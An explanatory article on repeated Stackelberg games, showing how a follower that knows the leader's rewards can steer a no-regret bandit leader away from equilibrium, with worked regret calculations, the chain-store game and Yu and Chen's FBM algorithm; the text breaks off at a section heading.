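# How a follower that knows the leader's rewards can steer a no-regret learner

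## Leaders, followers and learning by trial

In a Stackelberg game, one party, the leader, moves first, and the other, the follower, sees the move and responds. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described the model in 1934, and researchers have since applied it to tax policy, auctions, online platforms, and patrols against smugglers and poachers. In the classic version, the leader knows what the follower wants, works out how the follower would respond to each possible move, and picks the move that is best for itself.

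Often the leader does not know what the follower wants. If the two meet many times, the leader can learn by trying different actions and increasingly choosing those that have given the highest rewards. Good algorithms exist for this, with proofs of how little reward they lose. These proofs take the follower's behaviour as given, but a follower that knows the leader's rewards may gain by considering what the leader will learn from its responses.

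### The repeated game

Yu and Chen (2024), in *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, give a compact form of the repeated game. The leader has a finite set of actions and the follower a finite set of responses. Each pair of an action $a$ and a response $b$ has two numbers between 0 and 1 attached to it: $\mu_l(a,b)$, the leader's average reward, and $\mu_f(a,b)$, the follower's. "General-sum" means that these numbers need not add up to any constant, so the players' interests can agree on some pairs and clash on others. Play lasts $T$ rounds, and round $t$ has three steps:

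1. The leader plays an action $a_t$.
2. The follower sees $a_t$ and plays a response $b_t$.
3. Each player receives a noisy reward, with average $\mu_l(a_t,b_t)$ for the leader and $\mu_f(a_t,b_t)$ for the follower.

The rewards can be very noisy. In Yu and Chen's simulations, every reward is either 1 or 0, and the average is the probability of a 1. A player therefore learns very little from a single round and has to repeat an action many times to learn what it is worth.

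The only useful information the leader sees is its own reward. The follower may also see only its own rewards, in which case Yu and Chen argue that it cannot steer the leader and does best to pick its own favourite response each time. Alternatively, it may also observe the leader's noisy rewards and learn from them. An omniscient follower knows the true averages $\mu_l$ and $\mu_f$ for every pair from the start.

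A response rule $F$ is a fixed plan that assigns a response $F(a)$ to each leader action $a$. If the follower keeps to one rule, the leader's average reward for action $a$ is $\mu_l(a,F(a))$. The leader can then ignore the follower and treat the problem as a choice among actions, each with an unknown but constant average reward.

### Best response and equilibrium

The most obvious response rule is the best response, which gives the follower its highest average reward in the current round:

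$$F_{br}(a) = \arg\max_b \mu_f(a,b).$$

The Stackelberg equilibrium is the pair $(a_{se}, b_{se})$ that results when the leader picks its best action on the assumption that the follower always best-responds:

$$a_{se} = \arg\max_a \mu_l(a, F_{br}(a)), \qquad b_{se} = F_{br}(a_{se}).$$

Yu and Chen assume for simplicity that there are no ties, so that each action has one best response and the game has one equilibrium.

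Suppose an established firm can produce much or little, and a rival then decides whether to enter the market. Entry is profitable for the rival only if the firm produces little. The firm earns 0.6 with high output and no rival, and 0.4 with low output and a rival, so the equilibrium is high output and no entry. The firm would earn 0.8 with low output and no rival, but a best-responding rival always enters when output is low.

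### Two kinds of regret

Researchers judge a learning leader by its regret, the extra reward it would have earned by playing some better action throughout. This amount depends on how one assumes the follower would have responded to that action.

External regret applies the follower's actual response rule to the alternative:

$$R_{ext}(T) = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_l(a, F(a)) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_l(a_t, F(a_t)).$$

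If the rule changes over time, $F_t$ takes the place of $F$. An algorithm is no-regret if $R_{ext}(T)/T$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. Stackelberg regret compares the leader's earnings with the equilibrium instead:

$$R_{St}(T) = T\,\mu_l(a_{se}, b_{se}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_l(a_t, b_t).$$

When the follower best-responds, $F = F_{br}$ and the best single action in the first formula is $a_{se}$, so the two regrets are the same number. Under any other fixed rule they differ by

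$$R_{St}(T) - R_{ext}(T) = T\left[\mu_l(a_{se}, b_{se}) - \max_a \mu_l(a, F(a))\right],$$

which grows in proportion to the number of rounds unless the bracket happens to be zero. Take the firm again, and let it earn 0.3 from high output when the rival enters anyway. Against a rival that enters whatever the firm does, low output is the best single action, at 0.4. A firm that always produces little then has no external regret at all, and a Stackelberg regret of 0.2 in every round.

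Some papers define external regret differently, by freezing the responses that actually occurred. Defined this way, it can conflict with Stackelberg regret even when followers best-respond, as *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2019) shows with an example about spam filters. Senders alter their emails to get past whichever filter is in use. Once they have adapted, filter one errs on 20 per cent of emails and filter two on 25 per cent, so filter one is the right choice. Yet on the emails written to get past filter one, filter two would err on only 5 per cent. A learner that sticks with filter one therefore has no Stackelberg regret but a frozen-response regret of 0.15 per round, even though it could not have achieved the 5 per cent error rate, because senders would have adapted to filter two as well. The formula for $R_{ext}$ above avoids this problem because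 it applies the follower's rule to the alternative action too.

### UCB: try the action with the highest optimistic estimate

A learner that sees only the reward of the action it took faces a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler in front of a row of slot machines. It must sometimes try actions that look poor, in case they are better than they look, and this lowers its expected reward in those rounds. An algorithm for this problem is called a bandit algorithm.

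UCB, short for upper confidence bound, handles the trade-off by adding a bonus to each action's record. In the form that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed, the leader tries every action once and from then on plays the action with the largest index

$$\bar r_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}},$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the average reward from action $a$ so far, $n_a$ the number of times the leader has played it, and $t$ the number of rounds so far. Say that after 1,000 rounds the firm has tried high output 900 times, with an average of 0.6, and low output 100 times, with an average of 0.4. The indices are about 0.72 and 0.77. The firm tries low output again, because 100 noisy rewards are not yet enough to rule it out. Each further trial shrinks the bonus, and the bonus of a neglected action creeps up only with the logarithm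 of time.

The resulting guarantee is strong. If $\Delta_a$ is the gap between the average reward of the best action and that of action $a$, the expected regret after $T$ rounds is at most

$$8\sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0}\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_a} + \left(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_a \Delta_a.$$

For the firm facing a best-responding rival, the gap is 0.2. Over 100,000 rounds the bound is about 461, or less than 0.005 per round.

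The proof requires that the expected reward of each action stay the same, whatever has happened before. This holds if the follower has a fixed response rule, but not if it is still learning which responses it prefers. Yu and Chen prove that if the follower also runs UCB to learn this, the leader's regret grows in proportion to $T$ in some games. The leader's early rewards come from responses that the follower will later abandon, and they can make the leader avoid a good action for too long. Yu and Chen fix this by enlarging the leader's bonus to $\sqrt{S_0/n_a}$, with a constant $S_0$ large enough to cover the follower's learning period.

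### EXP3: weight actions by estimated past reward

The other standard algorithm, EXP3, does without any assumption that average rewards stay put. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, designed it for rewards that an adversary chooses. The leader keeps a weight $w_a$ for each of its $K$ actions, all equal to 1 at the start, and draws its action at random with probabilities

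$$p_a(t) = (1-\gamma)\,\frac{w_a(t)}{\sum_{a'} w_{a'}(t)} + \frac{\gamma}{K}.$$

The last term is forced exploration: every action keeps a probability of at least $\gamma/K$, however badly it has done. After receiving reward $r_t$, the leader forms an estimate $\hat r_a(t)$ for every action, equal to $r_t/p_a(t)$ for the action it played and to 0 for the others, and updates

$$w_a(t+1) = w_a(t)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\gamma\,\hat r_a(t)}{K}\right).$$

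Dividing the reward by the action's probability corrects for how rarely the leader plays that action. A reward of 0.6 from an action with probability 0.1 is counted as 6, but only in about one round out of ten, so the estimate is right on average.

With $\gamma$ tuned to the number of rounds, the expected regret is at most $2.63\sqrt{TK\ln K}$ for any sequence of rewards. With two actions and 100,000 rounds, the bound is about 980, roughly twice the UCB figure for the firm. The tuned $\gamma$ forces exploration in about 0.3 per cent of those rounds. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case, because the same paper proves a lower bound of order $\sqrt{KT}$.

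This kind of guarantee does not require forced exploration. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) presents a version of EXP3 whose only parameter is a learning rate. Yu and Chen add forced exploration at a rate of order $T^{-1/3}$, which is more than the leader itself needs. Their follower has to learn its best response to every leader action, including those the leader would otherwise drop, and can do so only if the leader keeps playing them. With this exploration, Yu and Chen prove that the probability of the leader playing anything but $a_{se}$ in the last round tends to zero as $T$ grows.

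### What the guarantee means against an opponent that adapts

Auer and colleagues apply EXP3 to games and note that its bound holds even when the opponent knows the algorithm and all its past draws. They show that in a zero-sum game with simultaneous moves, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the learner's average reward is at least the maximin value, the most a player can guarantee itself when it may randomise. If the follower instead sees each action before responding, a no-regret leader has a lower guarantee, $\max_a \min_b \mu_l(a,b)$, the maximin value without randomisation. This holds because action $a$ brings at least $\min_b \mu_l(a,b)$ on average, and a no-regret leader does about as well as its best single action.

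An adaptive opponent need not be hostile. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) uses the adaptive model to represent, for example, a self-interested agent that responds to the algorithm's moves. But when the opponent reacts to the past, small regret is weaker evidence that the leader has done well. In an example from *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012), the opponent looks only at the learner's first action. If that action was $y$, the learner suffers the maximum loss in every later round, whatever it does. Its ordinary regret is zero because all actions are equally bad in those rounds, yet any other first action would have avoided this loss.

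They propose policy regret instead, which compares what the learner earned with what it would have earned had it played the alternative from the first round and had the opponent reacted to that. No bandit algorithm can keep policy regret small against every opponent with unlimited memory. If the opponent remembers only a bounded number of rounds, a learner can bring policy regret down to order $T^{2/3}$ by holding each action for a block of rounds before judging it. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) still treats policy regret as the natural benchmark against strategic opponents.

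If the follower has a fixed response rule, though, policy regret is equal to ordinary regret. Arora and colleagues call an opponent oblivious if its behaviour depends only on the learner's current action, and the two measures are equal against any oblivious opponent. A follower with a fixed rule is oblivious in this sense, even if it chose the rule to serve its long-run interest.

### Current results assume a best-responding follower

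Research on learning leaders has moved quickly, mostly in a harder setting than Yu and Chen's. In the harder setting, the leader commits to a probability distribution over its actions, and the follower sees the distribution but not the action drawn from it. The follower also has one of several private types, which determines what it wants. Regret here means Stackelberg regret.

*Nearly-Optimal Bandit Learning in Stackelberg Games with Side Information* (Balcan, Bernasconi and colleagues, 2025) studies a leader that also observes changing circumstances, such as how crowded an airport is, but never finds out which type of follower it has just met. The paper reduces the regret from order $T^{2/3}$ to order $T^{1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors and constants, the regret over a million rounds falls from 10,000 to 1,000. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg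 Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also achieves regret of order $T^{1/2}$, with several followers at once.

In both of those results, the leader knows what each type of follower wants. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) removes that assumption. The leader can still achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ if it learns the follower's type after each round. But if it sees only the follower's action, then in some games every algorithm's regret is exponential in the number of bits needed to write down the follower's payoffs. For 32-bit payoffs, the bound is of order $2^{64}$.

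In all three papers the follower best-responds in every round. Personnat and colleagues state that their followers ignore future rounds, and describe this as consistent with the literature and reasonable for online platforms and security games. The assumption is easiest to accept when the leader meets a stream of different followers, none of whom expects to come back, and much harder to accept for a single follower that plays every round and whose rewards depend on what the leader learns.

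### The omniscient follower

The term "omniscient follower" comes from Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower*. Their follower shares the leader's reward, knows exactly how that reward depends on both players' actions, and always best-responds. Their running example is a robot learning a task alongside a skilled human. They find that even with such a partner, the number of rounds the leader needs can range from constant to exponential, depending on how the reward is structured.

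In the easiest cases, the follower's best response reveals what the leader needs to learn. In one game, the leader and the follower each choose a direction, and the reward is higher the closer each direction lies to a hidden target. The follower's best response is to point at the target, so a leader who sees that response without noise can learn the target in one round.

The hard end they call the "curse of expertise". The leader chooses a point $a$ in a ball, a hidden direction $\theta$ determines how good the point is, and the follower chooses a number $b$ between 0 and 1. The shared reward is

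$$(1-b)\,\theta\cdot a + b\,(1-\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Whenever the leader's point is worth less than $1-\Delta$, the follower sets $b=1$ and rescues the round. The leader thus receives the same $1-\Delta$ for every poor choice and gets no hint of where to look next until it lands close to $\theta$ by luck. Zhao and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that changes lanes aggressively while other drivers brake to avoid it: the car never experiences the crash that would have taught it something. For a problem with $d$ dimensions, the number of rounds needed to bring average regret down to $\epsilon$ is at least of order $(1/\epsilon)^{(d-2)/2}$. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ that means about ten thousand rounds in 10 dimensions and a billion in 20.

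So even a follower that shares the leader's interests exactly can do harm by best-responding, and Zhao and colleagues leave open how a more far-sighted expert should behave. Yu and Chen keep the term "omniscient" but no longer assume that the follower shares the leader's interests. Their follower knows both players' average rewards, cares only about its own, and may choose whichever response rule brings it the most once the leader has finished learning.

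## A two-by-two game in which the leader settles on the wrong action

Yu and Chen show how much such a follower can gain in a game with only two actions and two responses. The average rewards for the four pairs are as follows.

| Leader's action | Follower's response | Leader's reward | Follower's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | $b_1$ | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| $a_1$ | $b_2$ | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| $a_2$ | $b_1$ | 0.2 | 1 |
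| $a_2$ | $b_2$ | 0.3 | 0.1 |

A best-responding follower plays $b_1$ whatever the leader does, because $b_1$ earns it 0.1 instead of 0.05 after $a_1$, and 1 instead of 0.1 after $a_2$. The leader therefore earns 0.3 from $a_1$ and 0.2 from $a_2$, so the Stackelberg equilibrium is $(a_1,b_1)$. The follower would earn ten times as much if the leader played $a_2$, but the leader would lose a third of its reward.

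### The follower's rule

The follower can change the leader's choice by responding to $a_1$ with $b_2$ and to $a_2$ with $b_1$. The leader then gets a reward of 0.1 from $a_1$ and 0.2 from $a_2$. A leader with a no-regret algorithm tries both actions, finds that $a_2$ gives a higher reward, and settles on it. Play ends up at the follower's target pair $(a_2,b_1)$, where the follower gets 1 instead of 0.1 and the leader gets 0.2 instead of 0.3.

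The rule departs from best response only after $a_1$, which the leader soon stops playing except in occasional trials. After $a_2$, the follower plays $b_1$, which is its best response. So once the leader has settled on $a_2$, the follower plays the same action as an honest follower in nearly every round.

The follower has to know the leader's rewards to find this rule. Based on its own rewards alone, it would never have a reason to play $b_2$ after $a_1$, and whether doing so steers the leader away from $a_1$ depends on the leader's reward there. If $(a_1,b_2)$ gave the leader a reward of 0.25 instead of 0.1, the leader would still prefer $a_1$, and the follower would lose 0.05 a round with no benefit. Yu and Chen's general algorithm, which finds the best such rule in any finite game, makes the same check for each action pair the follower might target.

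The follower cannot push a no-regret leader below 0.2. The worst response to $a_1$ leaves the leader with 0.1 and the worst response to $a_2$ leaves it with 0.2, so its maximin value is 0.2. Randomising would not raise this value, because the follower sees the action before it responds. The leader therefore gets the same reward it could have secured against an opponent that wanted only to hurt it, even though this follower is pursuing its own reward.

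### The accounts for 10,000 rounds

Suppose the game lasts 10,000 rounds and the leader plays $a_1$ in 200 of them. The totals, in average rewards, are as follows.

| Course of play | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| 200 rounds of $(a_1,b_2)$ and 9,800 of $(a_2,b_1)$ | 1,980 | 9,810 |
| Always $a_2$, under the same rule | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Always $a_1$, under the same rule | 1,000 | 500 |
| The equilibrium $(a_1,b_1)$ in every round | 3,000 | 1,000 |

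The leader's external regret is 2,000 minus 1,980, or 20. Its Stackelberg regret is 3,000 minus 1,980, or 1,020.

The follower loses little by doing this. In each of the 200 punishing rounds, it responds to $a_1$ with $b_2$ and earns 0.05 less than it could have, a total loss of 10. Each round in which the leader plays $a_2$ instead of the equilibrium action earns the follower an extra 0.9, as much as it loses in 18 punishing rounds. The baseline of 1,000 is slightly too low, since a learning leader would also try $a_2$ occasionally against a best-responding follower. With 200 such trials, the follower would earn 1,180, still less than an eighth of what it earns through manipulation.

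The follower's own regret, meaning the reward it lost by not best-responding to the actions the leader actually played, is the same 10. Over 10,000 rounds, both players have almost no regret by these measures, 20 for the leader and 10 for the follower, yet play is far from the Stackelberg equilibrium.

### Why punishing rounds become rare

Two hundred trials are enough to tell the actions apart. If every reward is 1 or 0, the measured average reward of $a_1$ after 200 trials has a standard error of about 0.02, a fifth of the 0.1 gap between the actions.

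A leader that uses the standard UCB formula is more cautious and tries $a_1$ more often. UCB always plays the action with the higher index, so the two indices stay close together. If the measured averages equal the true ones, the numbers of trials $n_1$ and $n_2$ after $t$ rounds roughly satisfy

$$0.1+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_1}} = 0.2+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_2}}, \qquad n_1+n_2=t.$$

Solving this for games of different lengths gives the following approximate figures.

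| Rounds | Trials of $a_1$ | Share of rounds | Follower's average reward | Leader's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39 | 39% | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 25% | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 880 | 9% | 0.92 | 0.19 |
| 100,000 | 1,730 | 2% | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,490 | 0.2% | 1.00 | 0.20 |

At first the leader knows little and plays the two actions almost equally often. Later it tries $a_1$ less and less often. Between round 100,000 and round 1,000,000, the follower has to punish fewer than 800 times and gives up less than 40 in total reward by doing so, while it collects a reward of 1 in almost all of these 900,000 rounds.

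The better the leader learns, the less reward the follower loses by punishing it. But the follower takes these losses early and makes most of its gains late, so a leader can make manipulation unattractive to an impatient follower by deliberately learning slowly. This defence matters when a seller faces a returning buyer.

### Why low external regret does not protect the leader

The Stackelberg regret of 1,020 has two parts:

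$$1{,}020 = 20 + 10{,}000\times(0.3-0.2).$$

The first part is external regret, which the leader incurs by trying the worse action 200 times. A better learning algorithm can reduce it. The other 1,000 is the difference between the best the leader can do against a best-responding follower and the best it can do against this follower. No learning algorithm can reduce that difference while the follower keeps to its rule.

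The guarantees for UCB and EXP3 concern only the first part. They hold even when the leader abandons $a_1$, because $a_1$ earns 0.1 under the follower's rule. The leader never learns that $a_1$ can earn 0.3, because the follower never responds to it with $b_1$. More exploration would not help, since a leader that tried $a_1$ in 5,000 rounds would still see rewards averaging about 0.1 and would lose another 480.

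### Policy regret gives the same answer

Policy regret, the measure that Arora and colleagues proposed for opponents that react to the past, might seem better suited to a scheming follower. Write $u_t(x_1,\ldots,x_t)$ for the leader's average reward in round $t$ when its actions up to then have been $x_1,\ldots,x_t$. Policy regret is

$$R_{pol}(T)=\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a,\ldots,a)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(x_1,\ldots,x_t).$$

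Ordinary regret instead uses $u_t(x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1},a)$ in the first sum. Arora and colleagues call this a "peculiar situation", in which the opponent reacts to the actions the player originally chose while the player secretly plays different ones.

A player can have high ordinary regret even when it plays as well as possible. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a player earns ½ for repeating the action of its last two rounds and 1 for departing from it. If its last two actions differ, it earns 0 whatever it does. Playing one action for ever earns ½ a round, and no other course of play does better in the long run. Yet the player's ordinary regret is also ½ a round, because ordinary regret counts the 1 that a switch would have earned in each round but leaves out the 0 that would have followed.

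A small change to Yu and Chen's game produces the opposite error. The follower now responds to $a_1$ with $b_2$ unless the leader has also played $a_1$ in each of the previous ten rounds, in which case it plays $b_1$. A leader that scatters its 200 trials of $a_1$ never triggers this change, so it measures 0.1 every time, settles on $a_2$, and again has an ordinary regret of 20. But if it had played $a_1$ throughout, it would have earned 0.1 in ten rounds and 0.3 in the other 9,990, a total of 2,998. Its policy regret is therefore 1,018. This leader did make a mistake, which it could have avoided by playing each action for, say, 100 rounds in a row before judging it.

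Under the original rule, the follower responds to $a_1$ with $b_2$ no matter how often the leader has played $a_1$, so policy regret and external regret are both 20.

Policy regret in this form still compares the leader only with constant actions. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) allows comparison with strategies that change over time and react to the history of play. Its motivating example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player earns 0.2 if both defect and 0.6 if both cooperate. Two players who start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move earn 0.6 a round. Their external regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because defecting would have earned more in every round had the other player's moves stayed the same. Under the new measure, their regret per round goes to zero.

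Even this stronger comparison would make no difference in Yu and Chen's game. Against the fixed rule, the leader's average reward in each round is either 0.1 or 0.2, so no strategy can earn more than 2,000. All of these measures compare the leader's result with what it could have earned against the follower as it actually behaves, except Stackelberg regret, which uses a follower that behaves differently.

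The follower chose its rule because it expected the leader to adapt. If the leader were certain to play $a_1$ in every round, the follower would do best to respond with $b_1$, earning 0.1 a round instead of 0.05, and the leader would earn 3,000. The leader's choice of algorithm can therefore affect which rule it faces, and a regret measure that holds the follower's rule fixed leaves out this effect.

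### Has the leader been misled?

The leader's estimates of 0.1 and 0.2 for its two actions are correct under the follower's rule, although Yu and Chen write that the leader is "tricked into believing" them. A leader that knew the rule from the start would also play $a_2$, and would earn 20 more over the 10,000 rounds by skipping the trials. On this reading, the leader has correctly learned how the follower behaves and is doing the best it can.

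Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, describes having no regret as a relaxed notion of rationality, and notes that any reasonable learning algorithm will learn to best-respond to an opponent with a fixed strategy. The leader here learns to best-respond to the follower's fixed rule. Although the leader still moves first in each round, the follower has in effect taken over the leader's usual advantage of committing to a plan that the other player adapts to.

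"Misled" can also mean that the leader holds a false belief about what the follower wants. Suppose the leader knows its own reward for every pair of actions and assumes that the follower best-responds. When $a_1$ earns it 0.1, it will wrongly infer that the follower prefers $b_2$ to $b_1$ after $a_1$. A leader that runs UCB or EXP3 loses just as much but cannot be misled in this sense, because it tracks only the reward from each action and forms no beliefs about the follower's preferences.

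A false belief can even help the leader. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which the leader commits to its move first. Both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. An honest follower always defects, so the leader defects too, and both get −2. But if the follower pretends that mutual cooperation is worth 1 to it, and acts accordingly, the leader can safely cooperate, and both get −1. By contrast, the leader in Yu and Chen's game can lose a third of its reward without believing anything false.

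The remedy depends on which reading is right. If the problem is a false belief, the leader needs better information about what the follower wants. If the leader already predicts the follower correctly, that information helps only if the leader can use it to change the follower's behavior.

### If the leader also sees the responses

If the leader sees the follower's responses, it knows that $(a_1,b_2)$ gives it a reward of 0.1 and $(a_2,b_1)$ gives it 0.2. But it has no record of $(a_1,b_1)$, so unless it knows its own rewards in advance, it cannot tell that this pair would give it 0.3.

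If the leader does know them, it may try to infer the follower's preferences from the responses. But the follower behaves exactly like an honest follower whose two rewards after $a_1$ are swapped, 0.05 for $b_1$ and 0.1 for $b_2$. As long as the follower keeps to its rule, the leader cannot tell the two apart, however many rounds they play. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of pretence in general. In its setting, the leader learns by querying the follower's best responses or payoffs, and the follower answers as though its payoffs were different. The paper shows that in several versions of this interaction, the follower can always compute fake payoffs that are optimal or nearly optimal for it.

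Seeing the responses can also mislead the leader. In the 9,800 rounds in which it played $a_2$, it saw $b_1$, and playing $a_1$ against $b_1$ would have given it 0.3. If the leader assumes the follower's responses would have stayed the same, it will conclude that always playing $a_1$ would have earned 2,960 instead of 1,980. The difference of 980 is the frozen-response version of external regret. But if the leader switches to $a_1$, the follower switches to $b_2$, and the leader gets 0.1.

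The leader cannot remove this apparent regret by mixing the actions. If it plays $a_1$ in a share $p$ of the rounds, its frozen-response regret per round is $0.1(1-p)$ against always playing $a_1$ and $0.2p$ against always playing $a_2$. The larger of the two is smallest at $p=1/3$, where both equal about 0.067. There the leader earns about 0.167 a round, less than the 0.2 it would get by staying with $a_2$. Liu and colleagues cite a more general result from earlier work, that no player can guarantee vanishing external regret, in this frozen sense, against opponents who respond to its actions, and this game is a small example of it.

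Seeing the follower's responses does not protect the leader when the follower isn't manipulating it, either. In *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games*, Donahue, Immorlica and colleagues (2024) consider two players who both learn their own rewards from noisy feedback. They prove that, in the worst case, at least one of them falls short of its equilibrium reward by an amount proportional to the number of rounds, whether or not the leader sees the follower's responses.

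### If the leader knows the follower's rewards

A leader that knows the follower's rewards can see that punishing lowers the follower's reward by 0.05 each time, and may doubt that the follower will keep doing it. Economists have studied this situation as the chain-store game, which Reinhard Selten introduced and Kreps and Wilson (1982) analyzed in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*. An entrant decides whether to enter a market, and if it enters, a monopolist decides whether to fight or acquiesce. The entrant's best outcome is to enter unopposed, and its worst is to enter and be fought. The monopolist would most like the entrant to stay out, but would rather acquiesce than fight. Yu and Chen's game has the same preference order if $a_1$ stands for entering, $a_2$ for staying out, $b_1$ for acquiescing and $b_2$ for fighting.

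In a single round, the threat to fight can keep the entrant out, at no loss to the monopolist if no one enters, but it is not credible because a monopolist that faced entry would do better to acquiesce. Repetition does not make the threat credible if both sides know the rewards and the number of rounds. In the last round, the follower has no later rounds to influence, so it will respond to $a_1$ with $b_1$, and the leader will play $a_1$. Punishing the leader in the round before therefore achieves nothing. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the leader plays $a_1$ throughout and earns its 3,000.

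This argument fails if the leader has even a slight doubt about the follower's rewards. Kreps and Wilson let entrants assign a small probability to the monopolist being tough, meaning that it enjoys fighting. An ordinary monopolist then has a reason to fight early entrants, because acquiescing once would reveal that it is not tough and invite entry from then on. Entrants expect this and stay out. The main model has a new entrant in each round, but Kreps and Wilson note that the analysis is the same for a single rival with repeated chances to enter.

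Their formula applies directly to Yu and Chen's numbers. It depends on the entrant's gain from entering unopposed, divided by the difference between its payoffs when unopposed and when fought, which here is 0.1/0.2, or one half. With $n$ rounds left, the leader stays with $a_2$ as long as the probability it assigns to the tough type is above $(1/2)^n$. If that probability starts at one in ten, the leader plays $a_2$ in all but the last three rounds. If it starts at one in a thousand, the leader does so in all but the last nine. Over 10,000 rounds, a fully rational leader that starts with a probability of one in a thousand does almost as badly as a bandit algorithm that knows nothing about the follower.

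The leader could try to make the follower give in by playing $a_1$ regardless. It earns 0.1 less in each such round than it would by playing $a_2$, and if the follower gives in, it earns an extra 0.1 in each later round. The follower loses 0.05 a round while it holds out and keeps an extra 0.9 a round if it wins, so it has reason to hold out far longer than the leader. Kreps and Wilson also analyse a version in which each side is unsure of the other's rewards. Both may then keep fighting at a loss to protect their reputations, as in a price war.

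The leader would therefore benefit from knowing the follower's rewards for certain, but it may be unable to learn them by playing. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) studies repeated simultaneous-move games in which one player knows all the rewards and the other has only imperfect information. Each player chooses a learning algorithm with the other's choice in mind, and the paper looks for pairs of algorithms from which neither player would want to deviate. There is always at least one such pair in which the informed player obtains its Stackelberg value, the most it could earn by committing to a strategy first. For some distributions of games, no such pair gives the uninformed player its own Stackelberg value on average. Either the informed player's behaviour reveals too little, or it reveals enough but the uninformed player cannot exploit what it learns,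 because if it could, the informed player would have switched to an algorithm that kept it from learning.

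## The best manipulation in any finite game

With two actions and two responses, a follower can find its best rule by trying all four. With five of each there are 3,125 rules, and with ten of each there are ten billion. Yu and Chen's general algorithm avoids this search by checking only one rule for each action-response pair that the follower might want to reach.

### The follower's problem

An omniscient follower wants the highest average reward over a long game:

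$$\max_{F}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_f(a_t,F(a_t)), \qquad T\to\infty.$$

The leader's actions $a_t$ depend on its learning algorithm, which could make this hard to solve. But any no-regret leader that faces a fixed rule ends up playing its best action under that rule, so the follower doesn't need to know which algorithm the leader uses. It can choose a rule $F$ and a target pair $(a',b')$ together:

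$$\max_{F,\,(a',b')}\ \mu_f(a',b') \quad\text{subject to}\quad b'=F(a'),\qquad \mu_l(a',b')>\max_{a\neq a'}\mu_l(a,F(a)).$$

The inequality requires the target to give the leader a strictly higher reward than every other action does under the rule. Yu and Chen call a rule and a target that meet these conditions a "qualified manipulation". Honest best-responding is also a qualified manipulation, with the Stackelberg equilibrium as its target, because $a_{se}$ is by definition the leader's best action against best responses.

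This problem omits the follower's losses while the leader is still learning, because their average per round goes to zero over an endless game.

### Follower's Best Manipulation

Yu and Chen call their algorithm Follower's Best Manipulation, or FBM. It starts from a list of all pairs and works as follows.

1. Take the pair $(a',b')$ on the list that gives the follower the highest reward.
2. Build a rule that answers $a'$ with $b'$, and every other action $a$ with the response that is worst for the leader, $\arg\min_b \mu_l(a,b)$.
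3. Check whether the leader earns strictly more at $(a',b')$ than from any other action under this rule.
4. If it does, stop and use the rule. If not, remove the pair from the list and return to step 1.

In the market-entry game, the search ends at the first step. The rival's favourite outcome is to enter while the firm produces little, which gives the firm 0.4. If the rival enters while the firm produces a lot, the firm gets 0.3. The rival's best rule is therefore to enter whatever the firm does.

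The search takes longer in the following invented game. Each cell gives the leader's reward and then the follower's.

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3 |
| $a_2$ | 0.3, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.4 |
| $a_3$ | 0.1, 1.0 | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.1 |

A best-responding follower always plays $b_1$, so the equilibrium is $(a_1,b_1)$, where the leader earns 0.7 and the follower 0.5. FBM first checks $(a_3,b_1)$, where the follower would earn 1. It discards this pair because the leader would earn only 0.1, and $a_1$ guarantees the leader at least 0.4. It also discards $(a_2,b_1)$, where the leader would earn only 0.3. FBM then checks $(a_3,b_2)$, which gives the leader 0.5. If the follower answers $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_3$, the leader earns only 0.4 and 0.2 from those actions, so FBM accepts the pair. Play settles at $(a_3,b_2)$, which raises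 the follower's reward from 0.5 to 0.7 and lowers the leader's from 0.7 to 0.5.

Here the follower does not play its best response even at the target. It would earn 1 by answering $a_3$ with $b_1$, but the leader would then earn only 0.1 and switch to another action, so the follower gives up 0.3 every round. It could switch to $b_1$ once the leader had settled on $a_3$, and earn 1 a round until the leader's averages reflected the change. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) studies such switches against a UCB learner, but FBM uses one rule throughout.

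### Why the algorithm finds the best rule

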